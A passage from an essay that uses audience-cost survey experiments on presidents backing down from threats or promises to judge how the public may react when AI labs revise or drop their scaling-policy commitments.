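Levy and colleagues built on a 2012 experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, which found a much smaller effect. Levy's team reports that 33 percent of its participants approved of a leader who never got involved, and 39 percent approved of one who made a threat and then backed down because of new information. The 6-point difference was not statistically significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that a good reason can cancel the penalty for backing down than that it makes a leader more popular than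 staying out would.

*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) supports part of this. It repeated the 2014 experiment in the summer of 2021 and again found a penalty for backing down from a threat, but none for breaking a promise to stay out.

These results weaken the claim that audiences punish honest learning. Participants were generous to a president who had learned something, so a lab that reports a real discovery may face less criticism than it expects. But the participants were judging a war, not a company, and most were under 44. People who read scaling policies closely are also likely to be harder to please.

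Approval is also different from trust. Whichever way the president broke his word, the share of participants who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American promises rose by more than 30 percentage points. When he broke his promise to stay out, new information made this increase only a little smaller. A lab could likewise persuade people that it was right to drop a rule, yet have fewer of them believe the next one.

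Levy and colleagues suggest one reason participants judged the president more harshly for backing down from a threat than for breaking a promise to stay out. The threat specified what would set off the American response, so participants could easily tell that the president had not kept his word. They may have taken the promise to mean only that the country would stay out for now. The experiment did not test this explanation. If it is right, a lab risks more criticism by publishing a clear condition than a vague one, which supports the complaint that outsiders reward vague drafting.

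*Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) describes a general weakness of these surveys. Participants know very little about the invented president, so they guess why he changed course and whether he is competent. Some of the measured penalty may come from those guesses rather than from his breaking his word.

For judging labs, the more serious limit is that these experiments measure whether a justification persuades people, not whether it is sincere. Participants in the 2014 survey were told as fact that the president had received new information, so they had no reason to wonder whether he had made it up. When a lab announces that it has learned something, outsiders often need to find out first whether it really has.

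A justification can persuade people without containing any information. *Is There a Trump Effect?* describes an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition, in which the leader who backed down was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president. Both Trump and Obama lost less support if they said that backing down was "in America's interest". Even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this justification from him, although any leader could give it for any decision. The lab that said it ended its recordings program because a flexible approach would "serve researchers better" might also persuade people in a similar survey.
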